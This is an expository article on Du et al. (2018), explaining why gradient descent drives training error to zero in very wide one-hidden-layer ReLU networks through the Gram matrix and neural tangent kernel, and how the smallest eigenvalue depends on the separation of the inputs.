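# Du et al. (2018): why gradient descent fits the training data of very wide neural networks, and the Gram matrix proof

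## Background: the puzzle of zero training error

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the formula gives the right answers on a set of examples. Nearly everyone does this with some version of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly makes the small change that reduces the error fastest. On large networks, this often brings the error on the training examples to zero. The reason was unclear for a long time, even for very simple networks, because a method that relies on small local improvements can in general get stuck before the error reaches zero. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., October 2018) proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error on networks with one hidden layer, provided the layer is wide enough.

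### The network, the loss and gradient descent

Take n training examples. Each has an input x_i, which is a list of d numbers, and a label y_i, which is a single number. The network in the theorem has m hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(0, w_r·x), with r running from 1 to m.

Neuron r takes the inner product of the input x with its weight vector w_r and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A neuron is "on" for an input when w_r·x ≥ 0 and "off" otherwise. The network then sums the neurons' outputs, weighted by the a_r. Most authors call this a two-layer network, counting the w's as one layer and the a's as another, although it has a single hidden layer. Du and colleagues draw every w_r from a standard Gaussian distribution and set every a_r to +1 or −1 with equal probability. In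 their main result they keep the a_r fixed and train only the w_r, so there are md trained weights. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output roughly the same size for any number of neurons, since a sum of m terms with random signs grows like √m.

Write u_i = f(x_i) for the prediction on example i, and u and y for the lists of all n predictions and all n labels. The squared loss is

Φ = ½ Σ_i (u_i − y_i)² = ½‖u − y‖².

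Gradient descent with step size η replaces each w_r by w_r − η ∂Φ/∂w_r, where

∂Φ/∂w_r = (1/√m) Σ_i (u_i − y_i) a_r x_i, summing only over the examples for which neuron r is on.

Each training example moves a neuron's weight vector along that example's input, in proportion to the current error on the example, and only if the neuron is active on that input.

The standard theory of gradient descent assumes a loss that is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. This loss is neither, even with one neuron and one example. If a = 1, x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(max(0, w) − 1)². It is flat at ½ for negative w, falls to zero at w = 1, and then rises again. At w = 0 the slope jumps from 0 to −1, so the loss is not smooth. It is also not convex, because the slope of a convex function never decreases as w grows. Gradient descent started at w = −0.5 never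 moves, because the gradient there is zero. In the full network, each pair of a neuron r and an example i contributes a boundary of this kind, at w_r·x_i = 0.

Larger networks also have bad local minima. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, proved that for almost all practical datasets the loss of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinitely many local minima that are not global. For functions with kinks, theory offered only weak guarantees. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, showed that the limit points of a noisy form of gradient descent are all stationary, i.e. points where no direction leads downhill to first order. This guarantee is weak because bad points, such as w = −0.5 above, can also be stationary.

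### Random labels

Photographs of cats resemble one another, but gradient descent doesn't need labels that reflect such similarities to stay away from the bad places. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a class picked at random. They then trained ordinary networks on the result without retuning anything.

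A network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, about 1.2 million weights, reached 99.34% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 10.61%, about the same as guessing. A network with three hidden layers of the same width reached 100% training accuracy. On ImageNet, with roughly 1.3 million training images and a thousand classes, a large convolutional network fit 95.20% of the random labels. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, failed to converge on random labels once the experimenters added a penalty on large weights. In the other experiments, training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels.

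An explanation of zero training error therefore cannot assume that the labels make sense, but it may depend on the inputs. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, the error started to fall sooner than it did with random labels on real photographs. They guessed that this was because noise images are further apart than photographs of the same category, which makes it easier for the network to fit arbitrary labels. Distance between inputs also matters a good deal in the theory.

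Fitting the training set also determines very little about what a network does on other inputs. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compared networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels and found that they differed substantially on unseen inputs.

The usual explanation for this fitting is that the networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the examples, so some setting of the weights must fit. Zhang and colleagues made this precise by showing that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct d-dimensional inputs. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, where they fall at n different positions, and places one neuron's threshold just below each position. The first input then switches on one neuron, the second switches on two, and so on. This gives a triangular system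 of equations for the output weights, which can be solved from the top down.

The existence of a solution is not evidence that gradient descent will find it. In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) study a small convolutional network whose labels come from another network of the same form, so a perfect fit certainly exists. Without restrictions on the inputs, getting close to that fit is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Their network is not overparameterised, so the result does not directly apply to networks that are, but it does show that a perfect fit can exist and still be hard to find. They called the optimisation side of the random-label experiment "largely an open problem".

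### The Jacobian and its Gram matrix

The Jacobian J describes how a small change in the weights affects all n predictions. It has one row per example and one column per trained weight, and row i holds the derivatives of u_i. For the network above, row i consists of m blocks of d numbers. Block r is a_r x_i/√m if neuron r is on for x_i, and zeros if it is off. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(u − y), which Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) write out in full in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*.

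The Gram matrix H = JJᵀ collects the inner products between the rows. It is only n by n, however wide the network, and its entries have a simple form:

H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (the share of neurons that are on for both x_i and x_j).

The signs a_r do not appear because they square to 1. The entry H_ij measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on example j also changes the prediction on example i.

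For any list v of n numbers, vᵀHv equals ‖Jᵀv‖², which cannot be negative. A symmetric matrix with this property, such as H, is called positive semidefinite. An eigenvector of H is a nonzero v that H only rescales, so that Hv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. None of H's eigenvalues are negative, and the smallest is the minimum of vᵀHv over all v of length 1. It is zero exactly when some combination of the rows of J, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero. This always happens when the network has fewer weights than training examples.

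Each eigenvalue of H measures how easily training can change the predictions in the direction of its eigenvector. Suppose x_1 and x_2 have length 1 and inner product 0.8, and the network has four neurons: one on for both inputs, one on for x_1 only, one on for x_2 only, and one off for both. Half the neurons are on for each input, so the diagonal entries of H are 0.5. A quarter are on for both, so the off-diagonal entries are 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.7, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.3, so it is easier to move both predictions up together than to pull them apart. If the inputs were identical, every entry would be 0.5 and the eigenvalues would be 1 and 0. The network would then give both inputs the same prediction whatever its weights, so it couldn't fit two different labels.

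### Why a positive smallest eigenvalue makes the error shrink

Suppose for a moment that the predictions depended linearly on the weights, u = Jθ, with a fixed matrix J and a list of weights θ. A gradient step changes θ by −ηJᵀ(u − y). Multiplying by J gives the change in the predictions, and so

u(k+1) − y = (I − ηH)(u(k) − y),

where k counts the steps and I is the identity matrix. The weights have disappeared from the equation. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. With η = 1 and the two-example matrix above, the part of the error that the examples share shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per step and the part in which they differ by a factor of 0.7. After ten steps about 3% of the second part is left and practically nothing of the first.

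In general, if η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue, then

‖u(k) − y‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ_min)^k ‖u(0) − y‖,

with λ_min the smallest eigenvalue. Shrinkage by at least a fixed factor per step goes by the name of linear convergence, a slightly unfortunate term for something exponentially fast. The same argument works for gradient flow, the idealisation in which the steps are infinitely small and time t runs continuously. There the squared error obeys

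d/dt ‖u − y‖² = −2(u − y)ᵀH(u − y) ≤ −2λ_min‖u − y‖²,

so it falls at least as fast as e^(−2λ_min t). The labels enter only through the size of the initial error, so random ones do no harm to the guarantee.

For the real network under gradient flow, the chain rule gives exactly du/dt = H(t)(y − u). This differs from the linear model only in that H changes over time, because neurons switch on and off as the weights move. If λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of H, stayed above some positive number throughout training, the exponential bound would still hold, even though the loss is non-convex. The squared length of the gradient is (u − y)ᵀH(u − y), which is at least 2λ_min Φ, so wherever λ_min is positive, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero. Training can therefore stall at a nonzero loss only where H has a zero eigenvalue. In the one-neuron example, H is 0 for every negative w, which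 is where the run got stuck.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, later built a general framework on this inequality, a variant of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They argue that convexity is the wrong notion for overparameterised models, even close to a solution, because the weight settings that fit all n examples typically form a curved surface (of dimension md − n here), and a loss cannot be convex around a curved set of minima.

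### What was known by autumn 2018

One line of work studied the shape of the loss rather than the algorithm. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, proved that once md ≥ n, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error, for almost every dataset. The main argument is that Jᵀ(u − y) = 0 at such a point, so u = y if the rows of J are linearly independent. The theorem assumes "leaky" neurons, which let through a fraction of a negative signal, and random noise that multiplies each neuron's output. The statement can fail for the plain ReLU. In the one-neuron example, md = n = 1, but there is a half-line of differentiable local minima with loss ½. Even where the theorem holds, it does not establish whether gradient descent reaches a differentiable minimum or how long that would take.

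Other researchers analyzed the algorithm itself but needed assumptions about the data. Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, assumed Gaussian inputs and labels produced by an unknown "teacher" network of the same form. They showed that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a sample of the data, recovers the teacher's weights. *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) relies on similar assumptions, as does the positive result in Brutzkus and Globerson's paper. Proofs of this type don't apply to the random-label experiment, because its labels don't come from a teacher network.

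Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, came much closer that August. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to classify data that fall into well-separated clusters, using the cross-entropy loss (which penalises giving the correct class a low probability). If every example counts as its own cluster, the result covers arbitrary labels. Their proof relies mainly on the observation that in a wider network, a given neuron is less likely to switch on or off for a given example within a fixed number of steps. This let them compare the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", computed as if every neuron stayed on or off as it was at initialisation, and show that the pseudo gradient stays large until the error is small.

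The weakness is that the required width grows as the target error shrinks. In the simplified version of their proof, a step at error level ε lowers the loss by an amount of order ηmε², so progress slows as the error falls. The comparison between the two gradients holds only for about ε/(η√m) steps. To reach the target error within that many steps, the network needs a width of order 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithms and holding the other quantities constant, so halving the target error multiplies the required width by 64. By this argument, a wide enough finite network can classify every training example correctly, but the theorem does not show that the loss of any one network goes to zero.

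Two months earlier, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had instead started with infinite width. Their neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs, the inner product of the network's weight-derivatives at one input with those at the other. Its values on all pairs of training inputs form the Gram matrix of the Jacobian. They proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the kernel at random initialization converges to a fixed limit as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, and that in this limit it stays constant during training. With the squared loss, the network then follows the linear differential equation of the previous section, with a constant matrix. They also showed that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on a sphere, as long as the activation function is not a polynomial.

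Jacot and colleagues' kernel analysis contains nearly all the ingredients for a proof that training converges to zero error, but its theorem about training assumes a twice-differentiable activation function, which excludes the ReLU. They suspected that this assumption was only a convenience. The theorem also fixes a finite training time before letting the width go to infinity. It therefore gives no error bound for a network with, say, 10,000 neurons, and it does not cover unlimited training time, which the convergence proof needs. Mean-field analyses, which treat the neurons as a continuous distribution, also dealt with infinitely wide networks.

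## What the theorem says and what it assumes

The exponential bound holds as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above some fixed positive number. Du and colleagues ensure this by making the network wide. How wide depends on the limiting Gram matrix H∞, which is the average of the initial Gram matrix over the random starting weights:

H∞_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (π − θ_ij)/(2π),

where θ_ij is the angle between x_i and x_j in radians. The second factor is the chance that a random neuron is on for both inputs. It is one half if they point the same way and zero if they point in opposite directions. The smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is λ0.

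For inputs of length 1, every diagonal entry is ½, so the n eigenvalues average ½ and λ0 can be at most ½. The two inputs in the earlier example have inner product 0.8, which gives an off-diagonal entry of 0.318 and λ0 = 0.182. The four-neuron network in that example had an off-diagonal entry of 0.2 and a smallest eigenvalue of 0.3, because four neurons are too few to estimate the average well.

### The two guarantees

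Suppose that every input has length 1, that no label exceeds a constant C in absolute value, that λ0 is positive, and that the starting weights are random in the way described above. Choose a failure probability δ. If the width m is at least a constant times

n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³),

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, gradient flow satisfies

‖u(t) − y‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖u(0) − y‖² for all t ≥ 0.

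If the matrix stayed fixed at H∞, the exponent would be −2λ0 t. The theorem's exponent is half that, −λ0 t, because the proof only shows that the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2.

The second guarantee is for gradient descent with real steps. The width condition is the same, and the step size η may be at most a constant times λ0/n². Then, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖u(k) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)^k ‖u(0) − y‖² for k = 0, 1, 2, …

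Another factor of two has gone, this time to pay for the errors that finite steps introduce.

The number of steps follows directly. Since 1 − z ≤ e^(−z), the squared error after k steps is at most e^(−ηλ0k/2) times its initial value. It is therefore below ε once

k ≥ (2/(ηλ0)) log(‖u(0) − y‖²/ε).

With the largest permitted step size, of order λ0/n², the upper bound on the number of steps is of order (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε). *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) also lists the result in this form. It leaves out the initial error, which adds a term of order log(n/δ) to the logarithm. For n = 1000 and λ0 = 0.1, and with the constant in the step size set to 1, η is 10⁻⁷ and each step removes at least five billionths of the squared error. Reducing the squared error by a factor of a million would then take at most 2.8 billion steps, though actual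 training can be much faster.

### One width for every accuracy

The number of steps depends on the target ε, but the width and the step size do not. So for a fixed network and a single draw of starting weights, with probability at least 1 − δ, the same run eventually brings the training loss below every ε, however small. Each additional decimal place of accuracy takes the same number of extra steps.

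This was the main advance over Li and Liang, whose theorem needs a wider network for each smaller target loss ε. In practice, people train one network and its loss falls by many orders of magnitude. If the required width depends on ε, the theorem covers such a run only down to some loss and leaves open whether training then stalls.

With a fixed width, the weights also converge. The length of the gradient is at most a constant times ‖u − y‖, so the steps shrink geometrically and their total length is finite. At the limit, the network fits all n labels exactly, so the theorem proves both that an exact fit exists and that gradient descent converges to it.

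### How wide the network has to be

For n = 1000, λ0 = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives

10¹⁸/(10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) = 10²⁵ neurons,

before constants. The choice of λ0 is not to blame. Even at its largest possible value, ½, the result is 1.6 × 10²² neurons. The pair of inputs with λ0 = 0.182 already needs about 58 million neurons at δ = 0.1, to fit two numbers. The dependence on δ is steep as well, since cutting the failure probability by a factor of ten makes the required width a thousand times larger.

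The theorem does not give the values of its constants, but in Du and colleagues' proof they are larger than 1, which raises the required width further. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives explicit constants for a related theorem, and uses the proof assistant Lean to check an argument of the same type for gradient flow. Its network uses the smooth function tanh instead of the ReLU, trains both layers, and starts with its neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel. At δ = 0.01, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples in 8 dimensions, and up to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 examples in 16 dimensions. Zhu's width condition grows like n⁴/λ0⁴, and λ0 in the worst of these cases is about 0.05, so the constant in front must be around 400,000.

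All these widths are sufficient, but Du and colleagues do not claim that narrower networks fail, and there is good evidence that many succeed. Zhang and colleagues' network with 512 hidden neurons fit more than 99% of 50,000 random labels. For a training set of that size, the formula requires at least 10²⁹ neurons, whatever the values of λ0 and δ. The sixth power of n comes from a series of cautious estimates in the proof, and later authors reduced it considerably. But the 2018 theorem does not apply to any network that anyone has trained on a dataset of ordinary size, so it can only explain such training by analogy.

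### What the assumptions about the network are for

The Gaussian starting weights make the neurons different from one another. If every neuron were on for every input, H would be the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j, which has rank at most d and therefore a zero eigenvalue whenever n > d. The weights are also independent, so each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent neurons and, for large m, is close to the corresponding entry of H∞.

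The weights don't have to be Gaussian for this first purpose. Whether a neuron is on depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so H∞ is the same for every distribution in which that vector is equally likely to point in any direction. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) contains a similar result for the kernel that describes the outputs of an infinitely wide ReLU network.

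The standard Gaussian initialization also makes very short weight vectors rare. A neuron with a very short weight vector is close to the boundary w_r·x_i = 0, where a small change to its weights switches it on or off and so changes H. Arora and colleagues restate the theorem for weights with standard deviation κ ≤ 1 instead of 1, and the required width rises by a factor of 1/κ², which is 10,000 for κ = 0.01.

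Setting the output weights a_r to ±1 is mostly a convenience. It does not limit what the network can compute, because the first-layer weights can absorb any positive factor, as a·max(0, w·x) = max(0, (aw)·x) for a > 0. This choice also removes the a_r from H and makes the initial outputs average zero. Keeping the a_r fixed during training simplifies the proof because only the first-layer weights change. Du and colleagues also give a version in which gradient flow trains both layers.

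Du and colleagues fix the a_r and train the w_r, the weights inside the ReLU, so the loss still has the kinks and flat regions that the ReLU creates. The problem would be easier if they fixed the w_r and trained only the a_r, because the predictions would then be linear in the trained weights and the loss would be convex.

The factor 1/√m makes each entry of H an average over neurons, which converges as m grows, rather than a sum, which would grow without limit. It also makes the gradient for each neuron small, of order 1/√m, while the m neurons together can still change the output by a fixed amount. In a wide network, each weight vector therefore has to move only a little for the network to fit the labels.

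The factor also explains an apparent advantage over Li and Liang. Du and colleagues can use a step size that does not depend on m, and the first version of their paper presents this as a contrast with the earlier work, where the step size shrinks like 1/m. However, Li and Liang's network has no factor 1/√m and starts from weights that are smaller by the same factor. If w = √m w′, then

(1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(0, w_r·x) = Σ_r a_r max(0, w′_r·x),

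so the two networks compute the same function in different units. A step of size η′ in the small weights w′ has the same effect as a step of size mη′ in w. Apart from logarithms, the difference in how the step size depends on m disappears in the conversion.

The equation for the predictions relies on the squared loss, whose derivative with respect to u is u − y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, whose derivative is a nonlinear function of the predictions. No finite weights bring this loss to zero, so the theorem could not hold in the same form. Du and colleagues make no claims about other losses. Zou and Gu write that their own analysis, which follows the gradient instead of the predictions, extends easily to cross-entropy.

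Finally, each step uses the gradient over all n examples, so training is deterministic once the starting weights are drawn, and δ only has to cover the chance of a bad draw. A proof for stochastic gradient descent must also show that the noise does not move the weights too far. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so "gradient" there means the formula given earlier, which counts a neuron at exactly zero as on. According to Arora and colleagues, people also use this formula in practice.

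### What the assumptions about the data are for

If the inputs have length 1, then w_r·x_i is a standard Gaussian for every example at initialization, and no example can change a neuron's weights much more than another with the same error. Zou and Gu note that the lengths need only lie between two positive constants. If input i has length c_i, then H∞_ij is c_i c_j times its value for the unit-length versions of the inputs, so the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0 times the smallest c_i². Very short inputs are a problem because training can barely change the network's output on them, and very long ones because they produce large gradients.

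The bound on the labels limits the initial error. Before training, each prediction has mean zero and variance ½, so the expected value of ‖u(0) − y‖² is the sum of y_i² + ½ over the examples. The required width is proportional to this expected error, because the weights must move further when the error is larger. Replacing labels of ±1 with labels of ±10 raises the expected error from 1.5n to 100.5n, and so raises the required width by a factor of 67. Rescaling the labels avoids this increase.

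Du and colleagues assume nothing else about the labels. The labels need not come from a teacher network or have any relation to the inputs, so the theorem covers fitting random labels like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Because the guarantee holds equally for random labels, it cannot imply anything about the error on new examples, since no method can predict random labels it has not seen. Du and colleagues make no claim about test error. Arora and colleagues point out that the convergence bound is also the same for random and true labels, even though random labels take longer to fit in the experiments.

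The remaining assumption is that λ0 is positive. If it were zero, the width condition would require infinitely many neurons, and the bound would only guarantee that the error does not grow. A theorem that covers arbitrary labels needs some condition of this kind to rule out identical inputs with different labels, which no network can fit.

### The first version and the published one

The paper first appeared in October 2018 and was published at the ICLR conference in 2019. In the first version, λ0 > 0 is an assumption, supported by citations to two earlier papers. One is the paper on weight distributions mentioned above. In the other, *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions*, Xie, Liang and Song (2016) had already studied the same matrix. They drew the weights uniformly from a sphere. This distribution has no preferred direction, so it gives the same formula for H∞.

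Xie and colleagues also bounded the training error by the length of the gradient divided by the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of H. They proved that, with enough neurons, this singular value is large for most settings of the weights. They suggested that training starts among these good settings and stays there, but did not prove that it stays, which Du and colleagues later did.

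However, their result gives only limited support for λ0 > 0. It applies to inputs drawn uniformly at random from the unit sphere, in a dimension that grows with n, and photographs are not distributed this way. A reader of the first version could compute H∞ from the formula for a particular dataset and find its smallest eigenvalue numerically, but had no general reason to expect it to be positive.

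In the published version, Du and colleagues prove that λ0 > 0 whenever no two inputs are parallel. For inputs of length 1, this means no input equals another or the negative of another. Nearly any real dataset meets this condition once duplicates are removed, and one can check it without computing eigenvalues. The proof does not require the inputs to be random.

The published version also includes the failure probability δ in the width requirement. The first version requires a width of order n⁶/λ0⁴ for success "with high probability", while the published one adds a factor of 1/δ³, which is 1000 for δ = 0.1. Later papers therefore quote the theorem in two forms. Zou and Gu give the width without δ, and Arora and colleagues include the δ³ factor.

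The new result guarantees only that λ0 is positive. Two inputs that are almost parallel satisfy the condition, but their rows of H∞ are almost identical, so λ0 is close to zero. The required width grows like 1/λ0⁴, so a small λ0 makes it very large.

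## When the smallest eigenvalue is positive, and how large it is

The theorem is far stronger for some datasets than for others, because λ0 depends on the inputs. If all the inputs have length 1, λ0 depends only on the angles between them.

### Where the formula for H∞ comes from

H∞_ij is x_i·x_j times the probability that a random neuron is on for both inputs. To find this probability, take the plane through x_i and x_j. Only the part of w that lies in this plane affects w·x_i and w·x_j, and for a Gaussian w that part is equally likely to point in any direction. The neuron is on for x_i when the direction is within 90 degrees of x_i, which is a half circle with x_i in the middle. The directions that switch it on for x_j form another half circle, turned by the angle θ_ij. The two half circles overlap in an arc of length π − θ_ij, out of a full circle of 2π. For inputs of length 1, θ_ij =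 arccos(x_i·x_j), so

H∞_ij = x_i·x_j (π − arccos(x_i·x_j))/(2π).

### Why λ0 is positive when no two inputs are parallel

In their proof, Du and colleagues assign to each input a function of the weight vector:

φ_i(w) = x_i if w·x_i ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

H∞_ij is the average of φ_i(w)·φ_j(w) over random w, so for any list v of n numbers

vᵀH∞v = average of ‖Σ_i v_i φ_i(w)‖².

This average is zero only if the sum inside is zero for almost every w. To prove that λ0 is positive, it is enough to show that this forces every v_i to be zero.

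The function φ_i is constant on each side of the hyperplane w·x_i = 0 and jumps from 0 to x_i across it. If no other input is parallel to x_i, every other input's hyperplane meets that of x_i only in a set of lower dimension. Finitely many such sets cannot cover the hyperplane of x_i, so it contains a point z that lies on none of the other hyperplanes, and a small enough ball around z intersects none of them either.

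Inside the ball, all the functions except φ_i are constant, while φ_i is 0 in one half and x_i in the other. The sum Σ_j v_j φ_j(w) therefore differs by v_i x_i between the two halves. If the sum is zero almost everywhere in the ball, then v_i x_i = 0, so v_i = 0. The same argument works for every i.

The proof works for any number of inputs in two or more dimensions, however small the angles between them, so it gives no estimate of λ0.

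### Near-duplicates

For two inputs with inner product ρ ≥ 0, the eigenvalues of H∞ are ½ plus and minus the off-diagonal entry, so

λ0 = ½ − ρ(π − arccos ρ)/(2π).

If the two inputs are perpendicular, λ0 is 0.5. It is about 0.115 for ρ = 0.9 (an angle of 26 degrees) and about 0.027 for ρ = 0.99 (8 degrees). The number of neurons the theorem requires is proportional to 1/λ0⁴, so it is about 360 times as large for ρ = 0.9 as for perpendicular inputs, and about 112,000 times as large for ρ = 0.99.

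For a small angle θ, λ0 is close to θ/(2π). This is because a network distinguishes two similar inputs mainly through the neurons that are on for one and off for the other, and these are a fraction θ/π of all neurons.

In a larger dataset, the closest pair sets an upper limit on λ0. The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of vᵀH∞v over all v of length 1, including those that are nonzero only on that pair. Adding examples can therefore lower λ0 but never raise it, and one pair of near-duplicates among a million images makes it tiny. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same argument to bound the smallest eigenvalue of a neural tangent kernel by the distance between the two closest inputs.

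The small eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (1, −1), the difference between the two predictions. If the near-duplicates have the same label, there is usually little error in that direction, so the slow rate has little effect. The theorem also has to cover the case where their labels differ.

### Opposite inputs

To see why the theorem excludes opposite inputs too, take six inputs at the corners of a regular hexagon with its centre at the origin. The angles between them are multiples of 60 degrees, and the formula gives

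- ½ on the diagonal,
- 1/6 for neighbours,
- −1/12 for corners two steps apart,
- 0 for opposite corners.

The eigenvalues are 2/3, 3/4 (twice), 5/12 (twice) and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), with the entries in order around the hexagon.

This limitation comes from the network's architecture, so no width can overcome it. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the difference f(x) − f(−x) equals (1/√m) Σ_r a_r w_r·x, which is linear in x. Grouping opposite corners in the alternating sum f(x_1) − f(x_2) + f(x_3) − f(x_4) + f(x_5) − f(x_6) gives this linear function evaluated at x_1 − x_2 + x_3, which is zero for a regular hexagon. So whatever the weights, the predictions on the odd corners have the same sum as those on the even corners, and the network can't fit a label of 1 at one corner and 0 at the other five.

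Opposite inputs make λ0 zero only in some cases. A single opposite pair has λ0 = ½, the same as a perpendicular pair. If no two inputs point in the same direction, the jumps of φ_i can cancel only against those of the opposite input, which leaves a constant multiple of x_i from each pair. So λ0 is zero exactly when these x_i, one from each opposite pair, are linearly dependent. This always happens with more than d opposite pairs, such as the hexagon's three pairs in two dimensions.

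A simple remedy is to append a constant 1 to every input and rescale to length 1, which amounts to giving each neuron an adjustable threshold. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) does this before bounding the smallest eigenvalue. Two extended inputs are never opposite, and they are parallel only if the original inputs were identical, so λ0 > 0 whenever the inputs are distinct. For the hexagon, λ0 rises from 0 to about 0.068.

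### How close a finite network starts to H∞

Training starts from H(0), in which each entry is an average over m independent neurons that contribute either x_i·x_j or 0. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far such an average can stray from its mean:

P(|H_ij(0) − H∞_ij| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

There are n² entries, so the chance that any of them is off by ε or more is at most 2n²e^(−2mε²). Choose ε = λ0/(4n). If every entry is within ε of its mean, the square root of the sum of the squared errors is at most nε = λ0/4. No eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix can move by more than this amount, so the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ0. The chance of failure is at most δ once

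m ≥ (8n²/λ0²) log(2n²/δ).

Du et al. (2018) give the same order, (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ). For n = 1000 and λ0 = δ = 0.1, the bound comes to about 13 billion neurons, while the whole theorem requires 10²⁵. A good initial matrix H(0) therefore needs only a tiny fraction of the theorem's width, and the rest is needed to keep H(t) close to H(0) during training.

Even 13 billion neurons is far more than typical data requires. The calculation allows for the worst case, in which the errors in all n² entries combine to lower the same eigenvalue, but this is very unlikely because the neurons are independent. Later proofs need fewer neurons because they use inequalities for random matrices, which bound the whole error at once. According to the survey of earlier bounds in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), Andrea Montanari and Yiqiao Zhong showed that, for random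 inputs, the initial smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant once the number of weights md exceeds n, up to logarithmic factors, as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. Apart from the logarithms, this condition on md can't be weakened, since H(0) has a zero eigenvalue whenever md < n.

### Lower bounds from the separation of the inputs

The separation s is the smallest distance from any input to another input or to another input's negative. When s is small, it is almost equal to the smallest angle between the lines joining two inputs to the origin. With a lower bound on λ0 in terms of s, a reader can check the theorem's conditions by measuring these distances.

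Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019), in *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*, proved a lower bound on λ0 of order s^1.5/(log n)^1.5 for sufficiently wide ReLU networks. The bound depends on the number of examples n only through a logarithm, so λ0 does not have to fall sharply as a dataset grows, provided the inputs stay apart.

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, proved a lower bound of roughly s²/d³ and an upper bound proportional to the distance between the closest pair. They treat vᵀH∞v, without the factors x_i·x_j, as the squared size of a function on the sphere. They expand this function in spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sines and cosines, and show that enough harmonics can distinguish inputs at distance s. By an inequality of Schur, putting the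 factors x_i·x_j back cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue when the inputs have length 1. The bound from 2019 also requires only separation and is usually much larger, although Karhadkar and colleagues write that existing bounds depend on assumptions about the distribution of the data.

The best lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue so far is of order θ/√(log n), where θ is the smallest angle between the lines spanned by any two inputs. Zhao Song proved it in August 2026, as Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026) report in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*. Song also constructed datasets that reach this order, so the worst-case bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

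Becchetti and colleagues give a short proof of the same kind for related matrices, and it is easy to adapt to H∞. Write ρ for x_i·x_j. Since arccos ρ = π/2 − arcsin ρ, the formula for H∞ becomes a power series:

H∞_ij = ρ/4 + (1/2π)(ρ² + ρ⁴/6 + 3ρ⁶/40 + …).

All the coefficients are positive, and for each k the matrix with entries (x_i·x_j)^k is positive semidefinite, so leaving out some of the powers can only lower the smallest eigenvalue. It helps to leave out the low powers, because a high power makes the off-diagonal entries tiny and leaves the diagonal entries unchanged.

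Suppose only powers of at least N remain, and let τ be the sum of their coefficients. For large N, τ is about 0.13/√N. Every diagonal entry is then τ, and no off-diagonal entry is larger than τ(cos θ)^N in absolute value. By Gershgorin's theorem, the smallest eigenvalue is at least the diagonal entry minus the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in a row, for the worst row. This gives

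λ0 ≥ τ(1 − (n − 1)(cos θ)^N).

With N ≈ 2 log(2n)/θ², the bracket is at least ½. The result, for small θ, is

λ0 ≥ about 0.045 θ/√(log 2n).

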